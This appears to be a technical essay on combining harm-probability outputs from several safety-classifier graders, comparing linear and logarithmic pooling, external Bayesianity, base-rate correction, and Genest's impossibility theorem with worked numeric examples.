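The last row has as many subcategories as HarmProfile. Both graders still rate harm more likely than not, and they differ only in which harm they rate most likely. As the number of subcategories grows, each grader's leftover 10% is spread over more of them, so each grader gives less probability to the other's top subcategory.

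Near-zero scores do even more damage. Go back to two subcategories, keep both graders at 0.60 for harm, and shrink the smaller of each grader's two figures:

| Smaller figure | Larger figure | Probability of harm, pooled at the fine level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.453 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.277 |
| 0.001 | 0.599 | 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5999 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

The linear pool gives 0.60 in every row. Under the logarithmic pool with equal weights, each tenfold cut in the smaller figure divides the odds of harm by about √10 (3.2), no matter how small that figure already is. If the evaluator replaces zeros with a tiny constant, as Liu and colleagues do, the size of that constant determines the answer in the last row.

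Such small numbers sometimes carry information. A grader that gives fraud 0.0001 may have found evidence that rules fraud out. But a tiny probability can also reflect ignorance, as Alex Mennen shows in a forum essay called *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Two experts forecast the next 20 tosses of a coin. One considers all sequences equally likely and so gives each a probability of about one in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. The second expert is making the remarkable claim, since the first has only divided 1 by the number of possibilities. Likewise, a grader with no information about the type of harm will return very small numbers on a fine enough taxonomy, and the logarithmic pool treats them the same way as confident denials.

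Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors face a similar choice. According to *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections in tracking, and linear pooling is more sensitive to false alarms. A grader without a fraud policy misses every fraud, much as a sensor can miss an object. De Carvalho and colleagues suggest that an analyst can use outside knowledge to exclude an expert whose distribution covers too little. A safety evaluator would therefore check which categories each grader can recognize before multiplying the graders' probabilities.

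### When disagreement inside a group is evidence

Elkin and Pettigrew include the partition as a subscript in the rule's name because the rule has no definite result without it. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, also say that the rule can be defined only over a specified partition. One of their examples gives an evaluator good reason to choose the fine partition, at least in some circumstances.

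Someone tosses a coin twice. Two people start with the same probabilities: 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed sequence. The first person sees only the first toss, which is heads, and updates to 2/3 for heads-heads and 1/3 for heads-tails. The second sees only the second toss, which is tails, and updates to 2/3 for tails-tails and 1/3 for heads-tails. Both people give a nonzero probability only to heads-tails, so the logarithmic pool gives it probability 1, which is correct. The linear pool gives 1/3 each to heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-tails.

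Now suppose they want to know only whether the two tosses match. Each person gives "match" a probability of 2/3, so if they group the outcomes first, either pool returns 2/3, even though their combined observations show that the tosses differ. The affinity inside "match" is 0 because one person puts all of that 2/3 on two heads and the other puts all of it on two tails. This disagreement rules out a match, but grouping first discards it.

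Pettigrew and Weisberg credit Jean Baccelli and Rush Stewart with the general result. If people share a prior and each rules out some of the possible sequences, logarithmic pooling over the sequences gives the shared prior updated on everyone's evidence. They doubt that this strongly supports the logarithmic pool, since the harmonic average does the same, and since people who exchange full distributions over sequences could more easily exchange the evidence. The result also depends on the partition. Suppose one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 in a different 100. If they pool over hypotheses about the coin's bias instead of over sequences, they get the same result as if they had seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, although together they saw 100 heads in 200.

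Graders are like the two coin watchers if a low score means the grader found evidence against a category. If grader 1 had good reason to rule out fraud and grader 2 had good reason to rule out violence, the output would have to be safe, and the fine-level pool's shift towards safe would be justified. But both graders have read the same text, so they are more likely to differ in training or policy than in what they have seen. The shift is not justified when a low score reflects a gap in a grader's training.

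### Mennen, Sevilla and the cause of the inconsistency

Mennen's main example has three experts and three events, exactly one of which will happen:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert 3 | 25% | 25% | 50% |

If someone asks the experts only about A, they give odds of 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The geometric average of these odds is 0.481, or a probability of 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C also get 32.5% when she asks about each alone, so the three probabilities add up to about 97%, although one of the events must happen. If she pools all three events together and rescales, A gets 33.3%. The affinity accounts for the whole difference. The experts divide "not A" between B and C in the proportions 1:1, 2:1 and 1:2, which gives an affinity of 0.961. Dividing 0.481 by 0.961 gives odds of 0.5, or a probability of one third.

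One commenter called the example contrived, and another said he would simply rescale. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions someone had asked, and that asking about B and C could only raise it, as Hölder's inequality proves. He argued that the experts' disagreement about B and C therefore can't be evidence for A, because if an observation could raise a probability but never lower it, a rational person would have raised the probability before looking.

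This argument is strong when one side isn't split, as is usually true of "safe" in a harm taxonomy. It is weaker when both sides are split. In the coin example, grouping first always gives "match" a probability of 2/3. Pooling over the sequences lowers that to 0 if the two people see different results and raises it to 1 if they see the same result. The shared prior gives these cases probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so the average is still 2/3, as it should be if the changes reflect real evidence.

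Jaime Sevilla defended the logarithmic pool by arguing that the problem lies in merging outcomes. Suppose an expert reports that some evidence is four times as likely under B as under A or C. How strongly that evidence favours "B or C" over A depends on how likely B was relative to C beforehand. If B and C started out equally likely, the evidence is 2.5 times as likely under "B or C" as under A, which is the average of 4 and 1. If B started out three times as likely as C, the ratio is 3.25. Sevilla concluded that Bayesian updating is not well defined over merged outcomes, so it was no surprise that pooling went wrong when people merged first.

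Mennen concluded that the inconsistency comes entirely from the experts' different beliefs about B and C, given that A is false. He had considered a related explanation, that the pooling rule contains a hidden even prior. Such a prior would give A one half when the options are A and "not A", and one third when B and C are separate. He tested this explanation on continuous quantities. An even prior over the side length of a square is not an even prior over its area, so a hidden prior should make the pool give conflicting answers on the two scales. The answers agree, because the scaling factor comes out of the geometric average unchanged.

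The formula supports Mennen's explanation, because the affinity depends only on the experts' splits and their weights, not on a prior. An example in which the two explanations predict different results confirms this. Suppose one expert gives A, B and C odds of 1:2:1 and another gives 1:4:2. If we read these reports as updates, both favour B over C, so Sevilla's difficulty applies to each. But both experts divide "not A" between B and C in the proportion 2:1, so the affinity is 1, and the pooled odds against A are √18, or about 4.2, whether we merge B and C before or after pooling.

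Sevilla's explanation does fit multiplicative pooling, a close relative of the logarithmic pool. As Elkin and Pettigrew describe it, the exponents need not sum to 1 and most often sum to the number of people. With two graders, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities and rescales. Suppose both graders return 0.40 for safe, 0.30 for violence and 0.30 for fraud. Multiplying at the coarse level gives harm 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.692. Multiplying at the fine level gives 0.18 / 0.34 = 0.529, although the graders agree about everything. Here each distribution does act as an update, and the mistake at the coarse level is adding the two 0.30s instead of averaging them, as Sevilla's rule requires. If the evaluator starts from odds of 2 to 1 for harm, because two of the three categories are harmful, and multiplies twice by 0.30 / 0.40, she gets odds of 1.125. That is a probability of 0.529, which matches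 the fine-level answer.

The sharpened formula that Liu and colleagues use for quality ratings, with exponents that add up to about 1.43, has the same weakness to a lesser degree. If an evaluator used it for harm categories, the order of grouping and pooling could change the result even when all the graders gave identical probabilities. Suppose every grader gives safe a probability of 0.40 and spreads the other 0.60 evenly over 57 kinds of harm. The formula gives a probability of harm of 0.64 if she groups the harms before pooling and 0.24 if she pools first.

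## Shared evidence and changed base rates: does updating commute with pooling?

The logarithmic pool's answer depends on how the evaluator groups the categories, but not on when she applies shared evidence. The linear pool has the opposite pattern. Take the evidence about payment links in the running example, which is three times as likely under fraud as under violence or safe. With equal weights, the two orders give these results:

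| | Safe | Violence | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1, updated | 0.364 | 0.500 | 0.136 |
| Grader 2, updated | 0.190 | 0.024 | 0.786 |
| Linear pool, update then pool | 0.277 | 0.262 | 0.461 |
| Linear pool, pool then update | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.563 |
| Logarithmic pool, either order | 0.376 | 0.156 | 0.468 |

Under the linear pool, fraud is either slightly less or slightly more likely than not, depending only on when she uses the evidence.

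### The definition and a short proof

Write $L(c)$ for the likelihood of the evidence in category $c$. Only the ratios between categories matter, so the evaluator can use 1, 1 and 3 here. Bayes' rule turns grader $i$'s distribution into

$$p_i'(c) = \frac{L(c)\,p_i(c)}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_d L(d)\,p_i(d).$$

The number $m_i$ measures how strongly grader $i$'s probabilities predicted the evidence. A pooling rule $F$ is externally Bayesian if

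$$F(p_1', \dots, p_n')(c) = \frac{L(c)\,F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(c)}{\sum_d L(d)\,F(p_1, \dots, p_n)(d)}$$

for every set of graders' distributions and every positive $L$. The evidence is shared in the sense that the same $L$ applies to every grader. Madansky's memorandum for RAND, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, explains the name: to an outsider, the group's decisions should look like those of a single Bayesian.

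For the logarithmic pool, take the weighted product of the updated probabilities:

$$\prod_i p_i'(c)^{w_i} = L(c)^{w_1 + \dots + w_n} \times \prod_i p_i(c)^{w_i} \times \prod_i m_i^{-w_i}.$$

The last factor is the same for every category, so it cancels when the evaluator rescales. If the weights sum to 1, the first factor is $L(c)$, and the result is the original pool updated once.

If the weights don't sum to 1, the rule applies the evidence with the wrong strength. The exponents in the sharpened formula of Liu and colleagues sum to about 1.43, so if the evaluator updates before pooling, the formula raises every likelihood to the power 1.43. Evidence that should triple the odds of fraud would then multiply them by 4.8.

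External Bayesianity also saves work. In *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, Faria and Smith (1997) repeat Genest's point that a group pooling this way need not meet again after new data arrive. A safety evaluator could store one pooled distribution for each output and update it later without going back to the graders.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Evaluators often meet this problem when they move from a test set to real use. Suppose the two earlier graders' probabilities of harm, 0.9 and 0.5, are right for a test set in which half the outputs are harmful, but only 5% are harmful in deployment. Harmful outputs are then a tenth as common as before (0.05 instead of 0.50), and safe ones are 1.9 times as common (0.95 instead of 0.50). To correct a grader, the evaluator multiplies its probability of harm by 0.1 and its probability of safe by 1.9,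 then rescales the results to sum to 1. This divides the odds of harm by 19.

The correction has the same form as Bayes' rule, with 0.1 and 1.9 as the likelihoods, although nobody has learned anything new about the text of the output. Dietrich's *A theory of Bayesian groups* discusses a similar case, in which a group has probabilities only for the weather and then hears a forecast of rain. The forecast is not one of the weather outcomes, so the group can't update by ruling outcomes out, but it can multiply the probability of each outcome by the likelihood of hearing that forecast if the outcome is true.

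With equal weights, the evaluator gets:

| | Before correction | Correct each grader, then pool | Pool, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 90% | 32.1% | |
| Grader 2 | 50% | 5.0% | |
| Linear pool | 70% | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 13.6% | 13.6% |

Grader 1's odds fall from 9 to 9/19 and grader 2's from 1 to 1/19. The linear pool averages the resulting probabilities, 32.1% and 5.0%, to get 18.6%. If the evaluator pools first, the pooled probability is 70%, or odds of 7/3, and dividing those odds by 19 gives a probability of 10.9%. An alarm set at 15% would therefore go off only if the evaluator updates before pooling. The logarithmic pool's odds of 3 become 3/19 in either order.

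The 13.6% figure is consistent but may still be inaccurate, because the correction assumes that harmful outputs in deployment resemble harmful outputs in the test set, and that safe outputs in deployment resemble safe ones in the test set. If attackers in deployment write subtler requests than the test set contains, the estimates from both orders can be wrong by more than the difference between them.

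How the evaluator states the new information also matters. Evidence sometimes changes the probabilities of some categories without making any of them certain, and philosophers call the resulting update Jeffrey conditioning. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, showed that a rule is externally Bayesian exactly when it commutes with Jeffrey conditioning stated as ratios of new to old odds. The equivalence does not hold for updates stated as new probabilities. In the running example, suppose the evaluator sets every grader's probability of fraud to 0.20 and keeps each grader's ratio of safe to violence unchanged. The logarithmic pool of the altered distributions then gives fraud 0.224, whereas pooling first and then setting fraud to 0.20 gives 0.20. Setting fraud to 0.20 is a different update for each grader, because it raises grader 1's probability and lowers grader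 2's.

### Which rules are externally Bayesian?

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the only externally Bayesian formula is the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights that sum to 1. As Faria and Smith explain, this result applies to continuous quantities. It also assumes a "likelihood principle", meaning that, apart from rescaling, the pooled value at a point depends only on the individuals' values at that point. The formula must also be the same at every point.

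Two years later, Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, found a more general family. Faria and Smith give its form, which for harm categories is

$$p(c) = \frac{g(c) \prod_i p_i(c)^{w_i}}{\sum_d g(d) \prod_i p_i(d)^{w_i}}.$$

The weights must still sum to 1 but can be negative, and $g$ is any positive, bounded function that the evaluator fixes in advance. The theorem still assumes the likelihood principle but allows the formula to vary from point to point. It also requires that the outcomes divide into at least four non-negligible sets. A real harm taxonomy meets this condition, but the running example doesn't because it has only three categories.

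The function $g$ acts like a piece of evidence that the evaluator applies once to every output. If $g$ is 2 for harm and 1 for safe, and two graders both put the probability of harm at 0.50, the pooled probability is 0.667. Like the fixed distribution in Genest's linear formula, $g$ stops the pool from preserving agreement. Negative weights are less restricted here than in Genest's formula, because a power of a positive probability is always positive, however many categories there are.

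Dietrich's version covers any finite partition with more than two categories. He replaces the likelihood principle with two milder conditions. If every grader considers all categories equally likely, the pool must too, and small changes in the inputs must not cause jumps in the result. He also allows evidence that has likelihood 0 in some categories. The only rules left are logarithmic pools whose weights sum to 1. If likelihoods of 0 were excluded, he notes, the weights could depend on the graders' distributions in certain systematic ways. For example, shared evidence multiplies every grader's odds by the same factor, so in the base-rate example grader 1's odds of harm are nine times grader 2's both before and after the correction. An evaluator could let her weights depend on this ratio and still get the same answer whether she corrects or pools first.

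Anyone who wants to trust different graders on different harms has another way around the likelihood principle. *Composite Bayesian inference* describes a logarithmic rule that compares each category with a fixed reference category and can weight the graders differently in each comparison. The rule is externally Bayesian if the graders' weights sum to 1 for every category. Suppose the evaluator uses safe as the reference and gives grader 1 a weight of 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for fraud, with the reverse for grader 2. In the running example, the pooled odds of violence against safe are $1.375^{0.9} \times 0.125^{0.1} \approx 1.08$, and the odds of fraud against safe are the same. The pooled probabilities are therefore 0.316 for safe and 0.342 each for violence and fraud. Tripling the likelihood of fraud triples its odds against safe whether she updates before or after pooling.

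So weighting graders by expertise, which made the linear pool fail, is compatible with external Bayesianity. But it doesn't preserve the coarse probability of harm, which both graders put at 0.60. The pooled value is 0.684, and a different reference category would give another value.

### Should the evidence also change the weights?

The linear pool's two answers differ because the evaluator kept the same weights throughout. *Combining Evidence* shows what happens if she pools first and then updates. Each term $w_i p_i(c)$ gets multiplied by $L(c)$, and since $L(c)\,p_i(c) = m_i\,p_i'(c)$, the result is

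$$p'(c) = \frac{w_1 m_1\, p_1'(c) + \dots + w_n m_n\, p_n'(c)}{w_1 m_1 + \dots + w_n m_n}.$$

This is a linear pool of the updated graders, with each weight multiplied by how well that grader predicted the evidence. In the base-rate example, $m_1$ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.28 and $m_2$ is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.00. The equal weights become 0.28/1.28 = 0.219 and 1.00/1.28 = 0.781. If the evaluator corrects first and then pools with these weights, she gets 0.219 × 32.1% + 0.781 × 5.0% = 10.9%, the same as when she pools first.

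The formula also shows that fixed weights are harmless if all the graders gave the evidence the same probability, because the $m_i$ are then equal and the weights don't change. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that linear pooling is the only rule that satisfies the paper's other assumptions and commutes with updating whenever the experts agree on the probability of the evidence. In the running example both graders put harm at 0.60, so linear pooling commutes with a correction that treats all harm alike.

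*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends linear pooling for cases where one expert or model is roughly correct and nobody knows which. In a discussion with Sevilla, Mennen argued that the weights should then change with the evidence. If expert 1 thought some evidence twice as likely as expert 2 did, and the evidence then appears, expert 1 is now twice as likely to have the correct model and should get twice the weight. Sevilla replied that pooling gives no new information about the experts. Mennen agreed, but said that the evidence does. He therefore considered external Bayesianity a defect in a rule that treats experts symmetrically, because the logarithmic pool has this property only by ignoring what the evidence revealed about them. If the evaluator used the weights 0.219 and 0.781 in the logarithmic pool after the correction, she would get 7.8% instead of 13.6%, and the order of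 updating and pooling would matter again.

Lindley had made a similar complaint. According to Faria and Smith, he found it perverse that a group must settle its weights before seeing evidence that may show who the better forecasters are. Faria and Smith respond by generalizing the logarithmic pool so that weights can differ between parts of a problem and depend on past data.

Dietrich disagrees and calls the failure to update by Bayes' rule "a death penalty for the averaging rule". This objection applies to an average with fixed weights. *Combining Evidence* shows that, with updated weights, the linear pool follows from an ordinary probability calculation in which $w_i$ is the initial probability of picking grader $i$'s distribution and the new weight is its probability given the evidence. If the evaluator's weights express uncertainty about which grader is right, Mennen's reweighting is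 Bayes' rule, and 18.6% is a mistake. If they express something else, such as a policy of giving two developers equal weight, the calculation gives her no reason to change them.

A change of base rate seems to have nothing to do with how well graders judge, so reweighting them in response makes sense only if the appearance of this kind of output in deployment is evidence about them. Grader 1 rates such outputs as mostly harmful, and harm is rarer in deployment, so its judgments imply that these outputs should be only 0.28 times as common there as in the test set. Grader 2's judgments imply that they should be equally common. The evaluator can check this without labelling anything, by counting how often similar outputs occur in each place. If the ratio is near 0.28, she should trust grader 1 more, whatever weights the formula gives.

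### Evidence that only one grader has

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that all graders share. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that it doesn't apply when the sources being combined have distinct data. Suppose only grader 1 can look up account histories and so learns about the payment links. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool multiplies the odds of fraud against safe by √3, or about 1.73, instead of 3, discounting good evidence because only one grader had it.

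To count private evidence in full, the evaluator must give every grader a weight of 1, which produces multiplicative pooling. Dietrich proves that this is the only rule that updates correctly on every piece of private evidence and assigns equal probabilities to all categories when every grader does. He also proves that no rule updates correctly on both private and shared evidence of this kind. Logarithmic rules can't do both because private evidence requires each weight to be 1, while shared evidence requires the weights to sum to 1.

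The wrong choice can make a large difference when correcting for the base rate. Before correction, multiplicative pooling gives odds of 9 × 1 = 9, or a probability of 90%. Correcting the pooled odds once, by dividing by 19, gives 32.1%. If the evaluator instead corrects each grader's odds before pooling, she divides by 19 twice and gets 2.4%.

She can avoid this by pooling relative to a prior, which is a distribution $p_0$ that represents what was known before anyone looked at the output:

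$$p(c) \propto p_0(c) \times \frac{p_1(c)}{p_0(c)} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n(c)}{p_0(c)}.$$

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls this a generalized logarithmic pool with all weights equal to 1, and says it is exactly correct if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome. The result can depend heavily on the prior. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts with independent evidence both end up at 25%. If they started at 50%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 against, and the combined probability should be 10%. If they started at 10%, each found evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the combined probability should be 50%.

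With this rule the evaluator can apply a base-rate correction before or after pooling, as long as she corrects the prior too. The exponents are 1 for each of the $n$ graders and $1 - n$ for the prior, so they sum to 1. In effect the prior is an extra input with a negative weight, which the 1986 theorem allows. This doesn't contradict Dietrich's impossibility result, which is about rules that use only the group members' current probabilities.

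However, independence is a poor assumption for graders that read the same text. Pettigrew and Weisberg show how repeated evidence distorts multiplicative pooling. Two people each toss a coin and pool their opinions, then toss and pool again. One sees heads then tails, and the other sees tails twice. The second round of pooling counts the first tosses again, so they end up as if they had seen two heads in six tosses instead of one in four. *Composite Bayesian inference* describes two extremes. Weights that sum to 1 suit completely redundant sources and tend to produce underconfident results, while weights of 1 each suit independent sources and can produce overconfident ones. It recommends learning the weights from labelled data where possible. For a panel like the nine graders that carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, a sensible total weight is probably much closer to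 2 than to 9, although the 2.2 estimate was for verdicts, not probabilities.

### The level at which people share their opinions

Private evidence that only rules out categories causes no conflict, because its likelihoods are all 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Dietrich shows that logarithmic pools with positive weights handle such evidence correctly whether one person or everyone learns it.

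*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) shows that when people share a prior but learn different things, geometric pooling gives the prior updated on all their evidence together. If person $i$ starts with the prior $p$ and learns that the truth lies in some set $E_i$, they assign probability $p(\omega)/p(E_i)$ to each outcome $\omega$ in $E_i$ and 0 to every other outcome. The weighted product is therefore 0 for any outcome that someone has ruled out. For the remaining outcomes it is $p(\omega)$ times a constant, because the weights sum to 1, so rescaling gives the updated prior. The linear pool gives the same result only if everyone learned the same thing, because otherwise it keeps some probability on outcomes that someone has ruled out.

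However, people must share probabilities for outcomes detailed enough to express what they saw. This is why the two people in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example, who saw 70 and 30 heads in 100 tosses each, lost half their evidence by pooling over the coin's bias. Seventy heads don't rule out any bias strictly between 0 and 1, so they are graded evidence. For a bias $b$, the likelihoods are $b^{70}(1-b)^{30}$ and $b^{30}(1-b)^{70}$. With equal weights, the pool takes the square root of their product, which is $b^{50}(1-b)^{50}$, the likelihood of 50 heads in 100 tosses.

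The pooled distribution is thus centered in the right place but too wide. With a uniform prior, its standard deviation for the bias is about 0.049, whereas updating on all 200 tosses would give 0.035. The linear pool does worse because it peaks near 0.3 and 0.7, although the combined data point to 0.5.

If they share only their probability that the next toss lands heads, simple averaging works well. Suppose the second person had seen 50 heads instead of 30. Starting from a uniform prior, the two would put heads at 71/102 and 51/102, which average to 0.598, while someone who had seen all 200 tosses would put it at 0.599. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, for equal samples and a common family of priors, logarithmic pooling over biases and linear pooling over the next toss give the same probability of heads. The better rule therefore depends on whether the pooled probabilities are for the coin's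 bias or for the next toss.

The loss of evidence grows with the size of the group. In simulations by Igor Douven, groups of 50 that pooled logarithmically became more accurate when their members overreacted to their own coin tosses than when they followed Bayes' rule. Pettigrew and Weisberg attribute this to the lost evidence. With 50 equal weights, each toss counts for only a fiftieth of its value, and overreacting makes up for some of that. Their remedy is for each member to treat one toss as 50. An evaluator who averages the log-probabilities of many graders with different tools similarly dilutes what each tool found.

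### When grouping makes shared evidence unshared

Evidence that every grader accepts can require different updates for different graders once the evaluator merges categories. Suppose she learns that the sender signed the message with a real name and address, which she judges a tenth as likely if the output is fraud as if it is violent or safe. At the fine level, she makes the same update for both graders, multiplying the fraud probability by 0.1 before renormalizing. At the coarse level, grader 1's harm total falls from 0.60 to 0.55 + 0.005 = 0.555, a factor of 0.925, while grader 2's falls from 0.60 to 0.05 + 0.055 = 0.105, a factor of 0.175.

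As in Sevilla's objection to merging outcomes, grader $i$'s coarse-level factor is the average of the fine-level likelihoods, weighted by its within-group split:

$$L_i(H) = \sum_{c \in H} s_i(c)\,L(c).$$

The factor is guaranteed to be the same for all graders only if they split harm in the same way or the evidence is equally likely under every kind of harm. Otherwise, external Bayesianity doesn't guarantee that updating commutes with pooling at the coarse level, because it assumes the same $L$ for every grader. If the evaluator has pooled the two coarse figures into 0.60 and discarded the fine ones, she can't tell how to update. Grader 1's factor would give her 0.581, and grader 2's would give 0.208.

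If she kept the fine figures, the logarithmic pool gives harm a probability of 0.313 whether she updates before or after pooling. If she instead updates the fine figures, groups them, and then pools, the result is 0.376. The difference is again due to the affinity, which has risen from 0.553 to 0.756 because the evidence against fraud has brought the graders closer together on the kind of harm.

Base-rate corrections have the same weakness. Benchmarks such as AIR-Bench spread their prompts over many categories by design, and the mix in real traffic will be different. Suppose a test set is 50% safe, 25% violence and 25% fraud, while deployment is 95% safe, 0.5% violence and 4.5% fraud. An evaluator who corrects only at the coarse level divides both graders' odds of harm by 19, because harm falls from 50% to 5%, and gets 7.3% for each. If she corrects at the fine level instead, she gets 2.6%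 for grader 1 and 11.6% for grader 2. Grader 1's figure is lower because it suspected violence, which is very rare in deployment.

Baccelli and Stewart note that logarithmic pooling gives consistent results across different groupings only if everyone reports on the finest partition. A grader that returns only a probability of harm can't meet this condition.

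## Why no single rule passes both tests, and what can be given up

The linear pool has marginalization consistency but is not externally Bayesian, and the logarithmic pool is the reverse. Genest proved in *A Conflict Between Two Axioms for Combining Subjective Distributions* (1984) that the only rules with both properties copy one grader and ignore the rest. He called this "a generally unacceptable consensus".

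### The theorem and a sketch of its proof

Take a partition with at least three categories. If a pooling rule $F$ has marginalization consistency and is externally Bayesian, then there is one grader $k$ such that

$$F(p_1, \dots, p_n) = p_k$$

for every set of graders' distributions. Philosophers call such a rule a dictatorship.

Earlier results show that marginalization consistency forces the rule to be a weighted average of the graders' distributions and perhaps a fixed distribution $q$ with weight $w_0$. To see that $w_0$ must be 0, suppose every grader returns $q$, so the pool does too, and some shared evidence then changes $q$ into $q'$. If the evaluator pools first and then updates, she gets $q'$. If she updates first, she gets $(1 - w_0)\,q' + w_0\,q$. The two agree only if $w_0 = 0$, so the rule is a linear pool.

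For the last step, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* uses a case simple enough to check by hand. One grader, with weight $w$, gives harm a probability of 2/3, and all the others give it 1/2. The evidence is twice as likely under harm as under safe, so the updated probabilities are 4/5 and 2/3. The two orders agree if

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{4}{5}w + \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - w)}_{\text{update, then pool}} = \underbrace{\frac{6 + 2w}{9 + w}}_{\text{pool, then update}},$$

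which simplifies to $w^2 = w$. The weight must be 0 or 1. The same argument applies to each grader in turn, and the weights sum to 1, so one grader has all the weight.

One exception is a rule that ignores the graders and is always certain of the same category. If all likelihoods must be positive, this rule also passes both tests, because no such evidence can change a certainty. Pennock and Wellman (1999) exclude it in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* by also requiring the pool to return any distribution on which all the graders agree. They mention that Norman Dalkey proved a closely related result in 1975.

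The two tests conflict only when there are at least three categories, as when the evaluator divides harm into parts. With only safe and harm, there is nothing to regroup, so marginalization consistency holds trivially and the logarithmic pool passes both tests.

Relaxing external Bayesianity a little doesn't help. Suppose the pool may respond to shared evidence more strongly or more weakly than the graders do, as it does in multiplicative pooling, as long as the strength doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* proves that, for continuous quantities, the only such rules that also satisfy marginalization consistency are those that copy one grader and those that always return the same distribution. The paper also checks its list of rules against twelve desirable properties. Copying one grader satisfies ten, more than any other rule on the list, which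 is a good reason not to choose a rule by counting properties.

### The conflict on a category tree

On a category tree, each grader's probability for a leaf (a category with no further subdivisions) is its total for the parent category times the leaf's share in the within-group split. Suppose two graders disagree about both factors:

| | Safe | Violence | Fraud | Harm total | Split, violence/fraud |
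|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 90/10 |
| Grader 2 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10/90 |
| Linear pool over leaves | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.090 | 0.500 | 82/18 |
| Logarithmic pool over leaves | 0.625 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 50/50 |

With equal weights, an evaluator would expect a harm total of 0.50 and a split of 50/50, since the graders' opinions on each question mirror one another. The linear and logarithmic pools both give those figures if she pools the answers to each question separately. If she pools the leaves instead, the linear pool changes only the split and the logarithmic pool changes only the total.

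The logarithmic pool loses part of the total because of the affinity, which is 0.6 here. It multiplies the even odds of harm by 0.6, and odds of 0.6 are a probability of 0.375. The linear pool changes the split because each grader's influence on it is proportional to that grader's harm total:

$$\text{pooled share of violence} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.10}{0.90 + 0.10} = 0.82.$$

Grader 1 has nine times as much influence as grader 2 on the kind of harm, although the evaluator gave them equal weights.

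Each of these two failures is a failure of one of the two tests. Keeping the total is marginalization consistency, and keeping the split is external Bayesianity for one particular piece of evidence. Suppose a human reviewer confirms that the output is harmful but doesn't say how. Each grader then rules out safe, and its updated distribution is its split. If the evaluator updates the graders' distributions and then takes the linear pool, violence gets 0.50. If she pools first, it gets 0.82. As in the base-rate example, 0.82 is right only if the weights should follow the evidence, which here favours grader 1.

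### Pooling from the top down

An obvious repair is for the evaluator to use the tree. She pools the harm totals at the root, pools the splits separately, and multiplies the results. In the example she gets 0.50 for safe and 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 each for violence and fraud, so both the total and the split are what she expected.

However, both graders gave fraud a probability of 0.09, and the combined figure is 0.25. Grader 1 reached 0.09 as 0.90 × 0.10 and grader 2 as 0.10 × 0.90. Averaging the factors before multiplying loses the fact that each grader had one high factor and one low one. An alarm set at 0.20 for fraud would go off on an output that neither grader considers likely to be fraud. (The logarithmic pool over leaves has a milder version of this problem, since it raises fraud to 0.188.)

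The result also depends on the tree. A moderation pipeline might screen for fraud first and then ask whether whatever remains is violent or safe. Another might screen for violence first. Each order of questions corresponds to a different tree over the same three leaves, and the combined probability of harm changes with it:

| First question | Second question | Harm, linear pool at each step | Harm, logarithmic pool at each step |
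|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or safe? | Violence or fraud? | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fraud or not? | Violence or safe? | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Violence or not? | Fraud or safe? | 0.577 | 0.363 |

Pennock and Wellman found the same problem in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that put events in an order and give each event a table of probabilities conditional on the earlier events it depends on. Some researchers had proposed combining several people's networks one table at a time. In Pennock and Wellman's example, two agents judge events A and B:

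| | A | B if A happens | B if A doesn't happen | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Agent 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Average of each table, A first | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

The last figure is 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.525, which is lower than either agent's own probability of B. If both agents put B first in their networks without changing their beliefs, averaging the tables gives B a probability of 0.63.

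Pennock and Wellman prove that this isn't limited to arithmetic averages. Suppose a table-by-table rule gives the same answer for every order of the events. When an event comes first, its pooled probability depends only on the agents' probabilities for it, as marginalization consistency requires. When it comes last, its pooled probability given all the other events depends only on the agents' conditional probabilities for it, as external Bayesianity requires. Since the order doesn't change the answer, the rule meets both requirements for every event, and by Genest's theorem it must copy one agent or fail to preserve agreement.

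An evaluator who never changes her tree avoids this result. If she uses the logarithmic pool at every branching point, she can merge whole branches before or after pooling and get the same result. The order of updating and pooling also doesn't matter if the evidence is equally likely under every kind of harm, because it then multiplies every grader's odds at the root by the same factor and doesn't change how they split harm among its kinds.

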